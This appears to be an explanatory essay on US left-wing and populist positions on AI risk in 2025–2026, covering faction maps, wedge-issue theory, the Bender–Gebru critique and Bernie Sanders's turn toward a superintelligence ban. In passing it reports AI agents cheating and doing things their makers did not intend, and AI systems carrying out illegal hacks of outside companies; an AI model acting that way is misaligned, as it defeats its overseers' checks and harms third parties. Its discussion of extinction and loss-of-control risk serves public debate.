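# Left-wing and populist positions on AI risk: motives, coalitions and divided constituencies

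## What counts as AI risk, the left, populism and a wedge issue

Between 2025 and 2026, the dangers of artificial intelligence became an issue in US party politics, and some of the loudest warnings came from both ends of the political spectrum. Bernie Sanders, the democratic-socialist senator from Vermont, proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, fought the AI industry from the right. Their opponents were technology investors, several AI companies and politicians of both parties who want AI built fast. People disagree about why the left and the populists took up the subject, how long they can work together and whether their own voters agree with them.

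### Three families of AI risk

AI risk, in the widest sense, is any serious harm that people fear from AI. These fears fall into three groups, and a politician who calls AI dangerous may mean any of them.

One risk is loss of control. Some researchers expect developers to build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make them do what people want, or how to stop them. "Existential risk" refers to the worst case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, donors and campaigners who prioritize preventing such catastrophes.

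Another risk is job loss and concentrated power, grouped here because both follow from the same forecast. If AI does most paid work, workers lose their wages and bargaining power, and the money goes to whoever owns the AI. This could happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.

AI risk also includes harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes (fabricated pictures, voices or video of real people), chatbots that hurt children, biased decisions by software, and surveillance. Research and activism on these harms is usually called AI ethics. Many people who fear loss of control over AI expect it within a decade, so commentators' common division of AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term" is a poor one.

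Politicians seldom keep to one family of concerns. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon called AI the most important thing happening in the history of the species, then asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (August 2026) describes a camp of Republican sceptics, including Senator Josh Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, who worry about displaced workers, an unaccountable elite and the effects on children all at once. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (2026), treats Sanders's complaint as being about displaced workers, but the senator's support for a ban on superintelligence addresses a fear of losing control.

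Because "AI risk" covers different concerns, a senator worried mainly about teenagers using chatbots can vote for the same bill as one who fears extinction, and neither has to persuade the other. A listener can also infer very little about which laws someone wants from the statement that "AI is dangerous."

### Left, right and populist

*Exploiting the cracks* (van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, 2014), a study of Western European parties, describes the left-right divide as, at its core, a disagreement over redistribution and the state's role in regulating the economy. In the United States, the left in this sense is mostly progressives, meaning the left wing of the Democratic Party and its allies, including democratic socialists like Sanders.

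*The Populist Zeitgeist* (Mudde, 2004) defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should carry out the general will of the people. Many political scientists have adopted this definition. In everyday speech, "populism" is an insult meaning either crude, emotional slogans or crowd-pleasing promises meant to win votes, which Mudde argues are better called demagogy and opportunism. A politician can believe in populism sincerely or use it cynically, so calling Sanders or Bannon a populist does not imply anything about their motives.

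Populism separates the people from the elite on moral grounds. A definition from the University of Oslo contrasts this with socialism, which separates them by economic position. Sanders's attacks on billionaires can be read as class politics or as a charge of corruption, and his audience probably doesn't distinguish between the two.

Mudde calls populism "thin-centred" because it has few ideas of its own and attaches to a fuller ideology. His later lecture, *Populism in Europe*, adds that populism alone reveals little about what kind of world populists want. It tends to combine with nationalism on the right, where the people are the nation, and with democratic socialism on the left. Mudde's 2004 article classes both the French National Front and the Dutch Socialist Party as populist, though they would have agreed on almost no policy.

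AI politics has the same split. For Bannon, the elite are the "tech bros" and the people are Americans as a nation. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that right-wing populists also have a cultural reason to dislike coastal billionaires, since they remember years of what they saw as "woke" rule over online platforms. Democratic populists speak for workers, and can accuse the Republican Party of selling those workers out to big technology firms. Leicht thinks Republicans have a harder time turning against AI because doing so would wreck the alliance between technology investors and nationalists in Trump's coalition.

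That alliance is hard to classify politically. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) recommends viewing American politics as a contest between populists and defenders of institutions, with Trump's Republicans as the populists. The article acknowledges that Trump's order on AI doesn't fit this division, because it serves economic elites at the expense of consumer protection.

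Writers also disagree about what AI populism would be for. Jasmine Sun defines it as the worldview that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* quotes and rejects this definition. It predicts that the version that wins elections will leave the technology alone and promise retraining, protection for livelihoods and a share of the profits. Both versions fit Mudde's definition, though only Sun's leads to a ban.

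According to Mudde, populists treat opponents as evil and compromise as corruption, which makes them awkward partners in drafting a law. Mudde also notes that populists need not distrust experts. The Social Credit movement in Canada, for example, wanted the people to set the aims of policy and specialists to work out the means. A populist can therefore quote AI researchers without being inconsistent.

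### Wedge issues, ownership and salience

A wedge issue is one that politicians raise because it divides their opponents' supporters more than their own. The standard account is *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), by the political scientists D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields. According to the University of Arkansas's summary of the book, *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, campaigns target partisans who disagree with their own party about something that matters to them, such as environmentalist Republicans, rather than the ignorant undecided voters they are often thought to target. The book's opening example, according to a review on the political-science site Good Authority, is the speech Ronald Reagan's son gave at the 2004 Democratic convention in favour of stem-cell research, which many Republicans supported.

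Campaigns certainly use wedge issues, but it is much harder to show that one has won an election. Hillygus and Shields put persuadable partisans at roughly a quarter of voters in 2004, and estimated that 2.8 million people crossed to the other party in 16 battleground states, where George W. Bush's margin was only 200,000. But the estimate does not separate Republican defectors from Democratic ones, an objection raised in Good Authority's review, so the two flows may largely have cancelled out. Moreover, 89 per cent of Democrats and 93 per cent of Republicans voted for their own party's candidate that year.

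According to Van de Wardt and colleagues, a wedge issue does not fit the main left–right line of conflict and can divide a governing party or coalition, as race divided the Democrats in the 1960s. Their data on 14 Western European countries suggest that, where parties govern in coalitions, only those that have never held office exploit such divisions, because the others have to consider future coalition partners.

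AI has the first mark and may have too much of the second. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, published in August 2026, found it dividing both parties at once. Progressives in New York wanted a longer halt to data-centre building than their centrist Democratic governor did, while activists with roots in the conservative Tea Party movement protested against data centres that Trump's White House supports. Such an issue is risky to use because the party that uses it may split before its opponent does. For example, the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson judged that the Republican Barry Goldwater's use of race as a wedge in the 1964 presidential campaign probably hurt his party more than it helped.

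Issue ownership is voters' settled belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. The theory comes from Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), which argues that candidates talk most about the problems their party has a reputation for solving, and that election results depend on which problems voters have in mind. Democrats have traditionally owned education and welfare, and Republicans defence and crime.

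A party's reputation on an issue helps it little unless the issue is salient, meaning that it matters to voters, whatever their opinion on it. Bélanger and Meguid (2005), in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, tested this on the Canadian elections of 1997 and 2000, using surveys that asked people which party would be best on an issue and how important the issue was to them personally. Their results support the view that a party's reputation sways people who think the issue matters and has little or no effect on others. They also cite France, where most voters already thought Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front was the best party on crime in 1995, but this probably helped Le Pen only in 2002, when crime suddenly became a leading concern.

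Savage Minds reports a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 57 per cent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the reverse. Voters trusted neither party to deal with the issue, which Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster who ran the survey, called "up for grabs". These results do not measure how much AI matters to people when they vote, since someone can be very afraid of it and still vote on the price of petrol.

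### Allies who want different things

A blocking coalition is an alliance that can stop a measure without agreeing on what should replace it. In 1970 President Richard Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income passed the House, but *The Other Welfare Reform* in The Wilson Quarterly recounts how liberals and conservatives joined to kill it in the Senate Finance Committee. Liberals thought the plan too stingy and conservatives feared it went too far, but they only had to agree to vote no. Such a coalition runs into trouble when one of its members proposes a bill of their own.

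Partners can also want the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and their objection provides the public justification for the laws. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the same laws because they profit when their legal competitors are closed. Regulators don't object either, since the rule is easy to administer.

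Yandle's theory gives us a reason to look at who gains from the exact wording of a rule. People often cite it to discredit the Baptists, but it doesn't really support that. The Baptists may be sincere and may have had no contact with bootleggers, and Sunday closing may still be a good idea.

### The camps in late 2026

Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) sorts American AI politics into six factions. This is the classification of one organisation, the Higher Ground Institute, which Gage directs. Three of the factions spent heavily in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates.

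The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and thinks regulation entrenches the biggest firms and helps China. It wants preemption, a single federal rule that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to its main network, Leading the Future. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million.

The AI Safety camp wants binding rules for the companies building the most advanced systems, and wants both parties to adopt the cause. Its Public First network received $40 million from Anthropic, one of those companies. The AI Populists draw support from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They believe the problem is who controls AI. They want to make accepting the industry's money politically damaging, and they want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

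The other three factions are AI Ethics, the MAGA Populists and the Pragmatists. AI Ethics has influence but no campaign spending. The MAGA Populists, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", appeared in 2026 mainly as voters opposed to data centres. The Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because it gave money and asks for regulation of its own industry. The Tech Right's complaint about entrenched firms restates Yandle's theory. But the size of the donation doesn't show whether Anthropic is a bootlegger. That would require evidence that a particular rule costs Anthropic less than it costs its rivals.

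The factions mean different things by "safety". The September 2026 edition of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, notes that the word means extinction risk to one camp, bias and discrimination to another, and protecting children to MAGA, while the Tech Right hears an excuse for letting companies write their own rules. The factions can still vote together. Gage lists Sanders and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren alongside Bannon, Hawley and the libertarian senator Rand Paul as opponents of preemption, a coalition united only by what it wants to block.

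Saunders instead uses four groups, a pro-AI and an anti-AI wing in each party, and puts Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who wrote a state AI safety bill, among the pro-AI Democrats. Yet AI Safety donors backed Bores for Congress and Tech Right donors opposed him. Gage's scheme handles this case better, because a politician can want AI and also want it regulated. Both schemes describe politicians, donors and organisations, and Saunders warns against assuming that voters divide into the same four groups.

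### Key dates

The dates below follow Gage, with Axios for New York's moratorium.

- July 2025: the Senate votes 99–1 to strip a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: a Trump executive order sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district.
- By August 2026: New York is the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium, a one-year halt.
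- 3 November 2026: Democrats gain more than 40 House seats in the midterm elections.

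## Left-wing critics who dismissed AI risk, and the left-wing reply

The AI Ethics camp spent nothing on the 2026 elections, but much of the American left's language about AI comes from it. Its best-known argument draws political conclusions from a linguistic claim, that language models handle words without understanding them. On this view, talk of machine intelligence is therefore salesmanship. So are warnings that AI could kill everyone, which also distract from the people AI already hurts. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the arrival of very capable AI weakens some of them more than others.

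### Form without meaning

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in its output. The title compares such a model to a parrot, which can talk without understanding what it says. Gebru lost her job leading AI ethics research at Google over the paper, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026).

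Bender separates the form of a language, its marks and sounds, from its meaning, which connects words to things in the world. Bender's lecture slides (2026) explain the argument with an intelligent octopus that has access only to form and so learns only patterns in form. In the original version, written with Alexander Koller in 2020, the octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their replies, though it has never seen the things they mention. More text would not help the octopus understand them, and by the same reasoning no amount of improvement would give a language model understanding.

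Early chatbots made this easy to believe. In *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, a 2023 podcast from the left-leaning New Republic, Marsh and Pareene interviewed Bender and a reporter. The reporter described how ChatGPT had falsely named the law professor Jonathan Turley as a sexual harasser and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

The idea then spread well beyond linguistics. In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans collected versions of it in *The left is missing out on AI*, an article for Transformer that quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans argues that most people who repeated the point mistook a philosophical claim about meaning for a measurement of what the machines could do.

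As a measurement, it was badly wrong by late 2026. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question. The research group METR measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, puts this at 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. METR's headline measure requires success only half the time, and the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* warns that the latest scores are very noisy, but noise doesn't explain growth from seconds to hours.

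None of this refutes Bender's claim about meaning. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) accepts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models now solve long-open problems, but holds that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, which a list of theorems cannot replace.

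Other people also think the claim about meaning is false. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on *60 Minutes* in 2023 that predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the sentence. Kagan-Kans adds that developers now also train models to work through problems step by step, so "predicts the next word" may no longer describe them fully. This unresolved question matters less for politics than it seems, because a system that doesn't understand what a power station is might still be able to break into one.

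According to Bender's slides, the dangers of language models raised in the 2021 paper include environmental costs, training data full of dominant groups' prejudices, and fluent text that misleads people. These warnings don't depend on AI being weak, and text misleads more people as it becomes more convincing.

### Intelligence as a sales pitch

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna explain why investors spend so much on these "parrots" in *The AI Con* (2025), which calls AI a con that exists to make certain people rich. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the sales pitch to the term itself, which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. They wanted a label that would tie together several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. The label now covers chess programs, translation, protein-structure prediction and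 chatbots, so a success in one field makes the others look more impressive.

In Doctorow's version, companies that already dominate their markets need a new growth story to hold up their share prices, and AI provides it. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), Doctorow recalls saying yes when a student asked whether seven AI companies with no route to profit made up a third of the stock market, in a bubble that would burst and bring down the economy.

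In this account, workers suffer even though the product is bad. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) explains the recurring image in Doctorow's recent book. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to serve one, such as a driver working to an app's instructions. A boss who believes an AI salesman can sack workers even if the AI can't do their jobs.

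The claim that companies oversell AI has held up well, but the forecasts that went with it have been less accurate. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." The technology kept improving. Within weeks, as Kagan-Kans points out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released stronger models, and the mathematics results came a year later.

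The crash Doctorow predicted had not come by December 2026 either. It still could, since bubbles often last longer than their critics expect. But "no demand" was never a good explanation of the spending. By Bregman's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Bregman also rebuts a widely shared MIT finding that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. The 95 per cent included companies that had never run a pilot, and about a quarter of the companies that had deployed AI succeeded within six months.

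A better economic argument grants that customers want the product but holds that the companies selling it could still go bankrupt. *AI Is Too Expensive*, by the technology critic Ed Zitron (Where's Your Ed At), compares what the largest firms earn from AI with what they spend on it. Amazon's AI business brought in about $15 billion a year against investment plans of $200 billion. Most of the big cloud companies' computing power goes to two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which lose a lot of money themselves. Bregman answers that the data centres and models would survive their owners' bankruptcy, as the railways did in the nineteenth century. If he is right, a crash would ruin investors and might delay AI, but it can't be counted on to make the technology go away.

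### Extinction as an advertisement

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, left-leaning critics mostly responded reflexively that the industry was trying to scare people.

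In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls warnings that AI could destroy humanity "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, the warnings imply that AI is powerful, and therefore worth a great deal of money. The technology journalist Brian Merchant calls the same thing "doom marketing" in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026).

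Bender told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and close, and that journalists then ask only whether the machines will be good or bad. Gebru sees the warnings as a bid for power. In the interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she paraphrases the message as utopia if the right people control AI and apocalypse if anyone else does.

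The weakness of this argument is that a frightening claim can be good for business and also true. The argument gives a reason to discount what the companies say, but someone still has to look at the evidence from other sources. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but called the account of the labs' thinking "disconcerting (and plausible)".

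Several of the critics don't think the fear is fake, either. Seymour believes that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Doctorow's *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026) describes AI companies as places where the staff have terrified one another. If the researchers are sincere, the publicity is a side effect of their warnings, and the companies' critics need to show that the researchers are mistaken. Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to have been meant as advertising for them.

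Gebru's theory has a different problem. It can't be tested by watching what the companies do, because it explains both selling shares and not selling them. She links the talk of extinction to the companies' coming share sales and the defence contracts they want, but then says they are using that talk as an excuse to put off the share sales.

Seymour does engage with the danger itself, arguing that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He says researchers speak of its "goals" because this predicts its behaviour in situations they have tested, but a description of behaviour cannot cause anything, let alone produce a new goal such as self-preservation. Much of this could be true without removing the risk. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win. People who fear loss of control need only assume that a system which acts as though it had a goal will keep acting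 that way in untested situations. Talking Points Memo notes that AI agents often do things their makers did not intend, including cheating. Such behaviour makes untested situations worrying, even though it isn't evidence of a plot against humanity.

Disagreements of this sort are at least open to evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and found that the two sides differed over forecasts and causes, but rarely over present facts. The podcast leans towards scientific and technical argument, so it is a poor sample of the left. New facts will do less to settle Bender's dispute with the AI companies, which is largely about what "understanding" means.

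Critics who call extinction risk a distraction assume that attention to it comes at the expense of attention to surveillance, lost jobs and biased software. That may sometimes happen when news space or parliamentary time is limited. But Merchant's own account of September 2026 suggests the opposite. He thinks Coxon's warning spread partly because people were already angry about data centres and how the companies behaved, and that the fear of extinction may strengthen the movement against them.

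### Who pays for AI safety

The AI ethics camp and the AI safety movement have long quarrelled over money as well as ideas. Gebru names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as billionaires who put money into AI while warning that it might end humanity. She recalls that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he did not count climate change as the existential risk, he replied that climate change would not kill everyone and AI could. Gebru sees these as the fears of people so privileged that they can't imagine anything more ordinary threatening them.

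Organisations working on present harms also resent the competition. Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, complains in *The Critics are Right* that the AI safety groups have more money and seem to save their harshest criticism for the left. On the other side, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI risk programme at Cambridge, told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech.

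People can distrust donors and still believe AI is powerful. If anything, who pays the people writing AI's rules matters more as AI gets stronger. But a donor's wealth doesn't prove that a danger is imaginary, any more than the bootleggers' profits discredit Yandle's Baptists. The Tech Right also has billionaires. Mowshowitz, who supports the safety cause, believes that some attacks on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that provides much of AI safety's funding, are a deliberate attempt to make safety a partisan issue.

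### Weak machines and untrustworthy owners

Left-wing criticism of AI often claims both that AI doesn't work and that it works well enough to be dangerous in the hands of its owners, and these positions are hard to reconcile. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, mocks the idea that useless technologies will somehow help plutocrats oppress the world. Kagan-Kans finds the same inconsistency in writing about jobs, where greedy bosses are said to be replacing workers with something that can't do the work.

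AI can do harm even when it works badly. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Kelly Hayes opens an interview with Merchant by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". Bad software can deny someone a benefit, and a company can fire its staff before it learns that the replacement doesn't work.

Over a few years, though, the two positions lead to different politics. Someone who thinks AI is weak will want to expose the fraud, protect people from the damage and let the bubble burst, but will see little reason to plan for mass unemployment or negotiate treaties. Someone who thinks AI is strong and its owners can't be trusted has to decide who should control it, who should get the money and whether anyone should build the next version.

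By September 2026 Merchant was clearly arguing for the second position. He called the technology sophisticated, cited AI systems' illegal hacks of outside companies, and wrote that people should worry most about the corporations deploying it. Bender supports similar policies without conceding that AI is intelligent. She told El Español that governments should regulate companies, not a magical thinking machine, and listed privacy, fraud, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres. Most of these issues would be worth addressing whether or not language models understand anything.

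Neither Merchant nor Bender, however, offers much of an answer to the worry that the owners themselves could lose control of AI. Merchant says that AI has done harm because people programmed and directed it to. If that were always so, holding the company responsible would be enough, but a system could also do serious damage that nobody had ordered. Rules about who owns AI or profits from it would not address that case either.

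### The reply from within the left

Some of the strongest criticism of this dismissiveness came from people who shared the critics' politics. Garrison Lovely wrote the cover story for Jacobin's winter issue on AI in early 2024, after five months of work and interviews or correspondence with about three dozen people. He argued in familiar socialist terms that an obedient AI as capable as a person would be the ideal worker for capital, since it would never need a wage or join a union. He saw no reason to expect companies to hold back on AI when they already profit from activities that endanger everyone. Lovely thought the feud between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hid a more important division, between those who want AI to make money and those who want it to serve people.

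Lovely's friends on the left liked to tell him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with humanity's. This did not reassure him, because if it is true, the left has more reason to worry about what companies under competitive pressure will build.

Kagan-Kans wrote two years later, when AI systems were much better, and was less patient. The essay compares "it just predicts the next word" to the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it is only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. Both arguments use a true or nearly true description of a mechanism in place of an estimate of its effects.

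The essay gives several reasons why intelligent people made this mistake. The technology industry had just spent a decade promoting cryptocurrency, which the left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig calls useless for production. AI executives say their product might destroy the world but build it anyway, so newcomers conclude that they are either psychopaths or liars. The left also tends to trust universities, but researchers who expected rapid progress had left them for companies with more computing power. The essay is less critical of elected politicians than of intellectuals, and Bernie Sanders is its main exception to the left's neglect of AI risk.

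Bracy mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans about the politics but thinks both sides are having the wrong argument. Whether AI is hype "doesn't really matter", she writes, because it is already reshaping society. The left talks about algorithmic bias and corporate power, while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human. Setting aside the question of hype is good advice for persuasion, but it works for policy only for a while, because a programme to retrain a few displaced workers would help little if AI could do most jobs. Douthat presses the left on whether to defend human work or demand a share of the wealth that machines produce.

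Bregman compares AI sceptics, including those on his own side, to climate deniers ("The deniers are us"). Climate deniers first said that the planet was not warming, then that people were not the cause, then that it would not be so bad. He argues that AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, from "it can't reason" to "no serious business uses it" to "the economics don't add up".

The comparison with climate denial fits the failed forecasts well but the rest less well. Climate scientists could explain why more carbon dioxide would cause more warming, whereas METR's curve is a trend that could change. Oil companies played down the danger of their product, while AI companies advertise the power of theirs, so people had good reason to be suspicious of them. The ethics camp, unlike climate deniers, was also warning about harm from the start.

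People who take AI seriously can still disagree about what to do about it. Bregman rejects a moratorium because he thinks construction would move to other states or to autocracies. He wants government institutes that test AI, treaties modelled on nuclear arms control, and far more data centres in Europe. A socialist could accept all of his account of AI's abilities and still want to ban superintelligence.

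### The critics' answers

Gita Jackson replied to Kagan-Kans within the week in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson writes that leftists like high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and judge AI by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods. So far it hasn't for most people who aren't getting rich from it. This is a reasonable test of whether to welcome a technology, but it doesn't measure how powerful the technology is. Jackson addresses AI's abilities only by insisting that doing the same sum billions of times doesn't turn it into reasoning, and cites chatbots' failure to count the Rs in "strawberry" as proof. October's mathematics results make that position hard to defend.

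Merchant replied that the left was already leading on the issue, an argument Bracy found partly persuasive. Unions and civil-rights groups had been winning protections in California while critics complained that the left was absent. In *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, the media scholar Olivier Jutel (2026) limited himself to the economic criticism, calling the industry a monstrous waste that depends on monopolising humanity's intellectual and creative work.

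By the end of 2026 the most prominent sceptics had not changed their minds about extinction. Bender became firmer, urging people in an August post to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for outright resistance to AI (Bender, 2026) and repeating in November that no mind exists behind the text. Gebru said the same month that magical machine gods don't exist and that the warnings were the old story with more money behind it. Salvaggio (2026) notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the parrot analogy that year, as people increasingly disputed it.

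Doctorow's position shifted slightly. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, found him alarmed by the circular financing of AI companies but not worried about an existential threat. By September his slogan was that language models are real and "AI" is fake, a larger concession than calling them "spicy autocomplete". Merchant conceded the most about the technology but still told readers that it would not go rogue and kill them. Jacobin put Lovely's warning on its cover in 2024 and published Seymour's dismissal of such warnings in 2026.

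## Bernie Sanders: from job losses to a bill banning superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, whom Kagan-Kans singled out as the exception to the left's neglect of AI risk, came to the subject through his concern about wages. In a 2025 Gizmodo interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he considered who benefits from AI to be "the most important issue". He complained that companies had kept almost all the gains from fifty years of rising productivity, and he feared they would keep the gains from AI too. He wanted a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

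Loss of control came up later in the conversation, as other people's worry. Sanders had just been on the phone with a leading AI expert, whom he wouldn't name, who feared that humans would be unable to control the technology. Sanders said this was not science fiction. But the remedies he offered were for workers, such as shorter hours and more militant unions.

Sanders told Drummond in *Bernie Sanders Saw This Coming* (2026), an interview for WIRED, that the silence in Congress prompted him to start talking to people like Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he held a town meeting at Georgetown University in 2025. Sanders recalls that Hinton saw a strong possibility that an AI smarter than people would become independent of human control. Sanders calls himself an "anti-nerd" who struggles with his television, so he relies on scientists' judgment of the danger and quotes them heavily in his later speeches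 and op-eds. In one op-ed for The Guardian, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

### From the end of the list to the top

This fear did not yet dominate his public remarks. In February 2026, after several days of meetings with technology executives, Sanders spoke at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House. According to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*, Sanders spoke mainly about jobs and people who depend on chatbots for emotional support. He called for a moratorium on new data centres. Khanna shared his anger at the billionaires but preferred to "steer" AI rather than impose a moratorium, with an emphasis on renewable energy and water efficiency for data centres.

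On 25 March Sanders introduced the moratorium as a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A draft dated the day before (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a call by Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Sanders proposed a ban himself more than five months later.

In two op-eds promoting the bill, Sanders raised extinction only after other concerns. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, for The Wall Street Journal, covers jobs, lonely teenagers, privacy, deepfakes and electricity bills before turning to the survival of the human race. *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class*, for Fox News, is mostly about replaced workers and compares the industry's promises to corporate America's promises about free trade in the 1990s. The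 existential threat comes "last, but certainly not least", with a call for the international community to prevent it. The only law Sanders calls for in either piece is the data-centre moratorium, which might slow the most dangerous systems but would not forbid anyone to build them.

In late April Sanders held an event on Capitol Hill devoted entirely to the risk of humans losing control of AI. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. He was joined by Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Sanders told them that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark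 thought the risk was probably a lot higher than 20 per cent if AI stayed unregulated, and Krueger put it above 50 per cent if nobody acted.

Zeng agreed about the danger but described it differently. Zeng sees current AI as a powerful information-processing system that doesn't understand anything, and expects people who believe it does to let it make decisions it shouldn't. This is close to Bender's claim about language models, and Zeng uses it as a reason to fear catastrophe. Zeng also disagreed with Krueger about the long run, and hoped that people could eventually build an altruistic superintelligence.

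The guest list drew more attention than the arguments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Fox News accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials. Xue and Zeng are academics, though both sit on the expert committee that advises China's government on AI, and Xue chairs it. Their presence shows that some influential people in China share the worry, but not that Beijing would sign a treaty.

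### Power and probability

By the summer Sanders was making two arguments against the AI companies, and either could be right without the other.

The argument about power is the older one, and Sanders had made versions of it for decades before ChatGPT. He argues that a handful of billionaires are deciding what kind of world everyone will live in and using their money to stop Congress from interfering. He expects the companies to eventually offer the public some cash, perhaps a couple of thousand dollars a year, but thinks that would miss the point. "Money is one thing, power is another thing," he told Drummond.

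Sanders argues that even a small chance of losing everything is too much. In the same interview, he said that whether the likelihood of calamity is 3, 5 or 8 per cent, the future of the entire human race is at stake and somebody ought to do something. A 3 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later. His argument doesn't depend on his panellists' much higher estimates being right. If Hinton's 20 per cent is ten times too high, the expected loss is still 160 million lives.

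An expected loss that large is a good reason to act, but it doesn't settle which law to pass. A law has to lower the probability of that loss, and one that let a more reckless developer take the lead might raise it. The percentages are also experts' judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate them.

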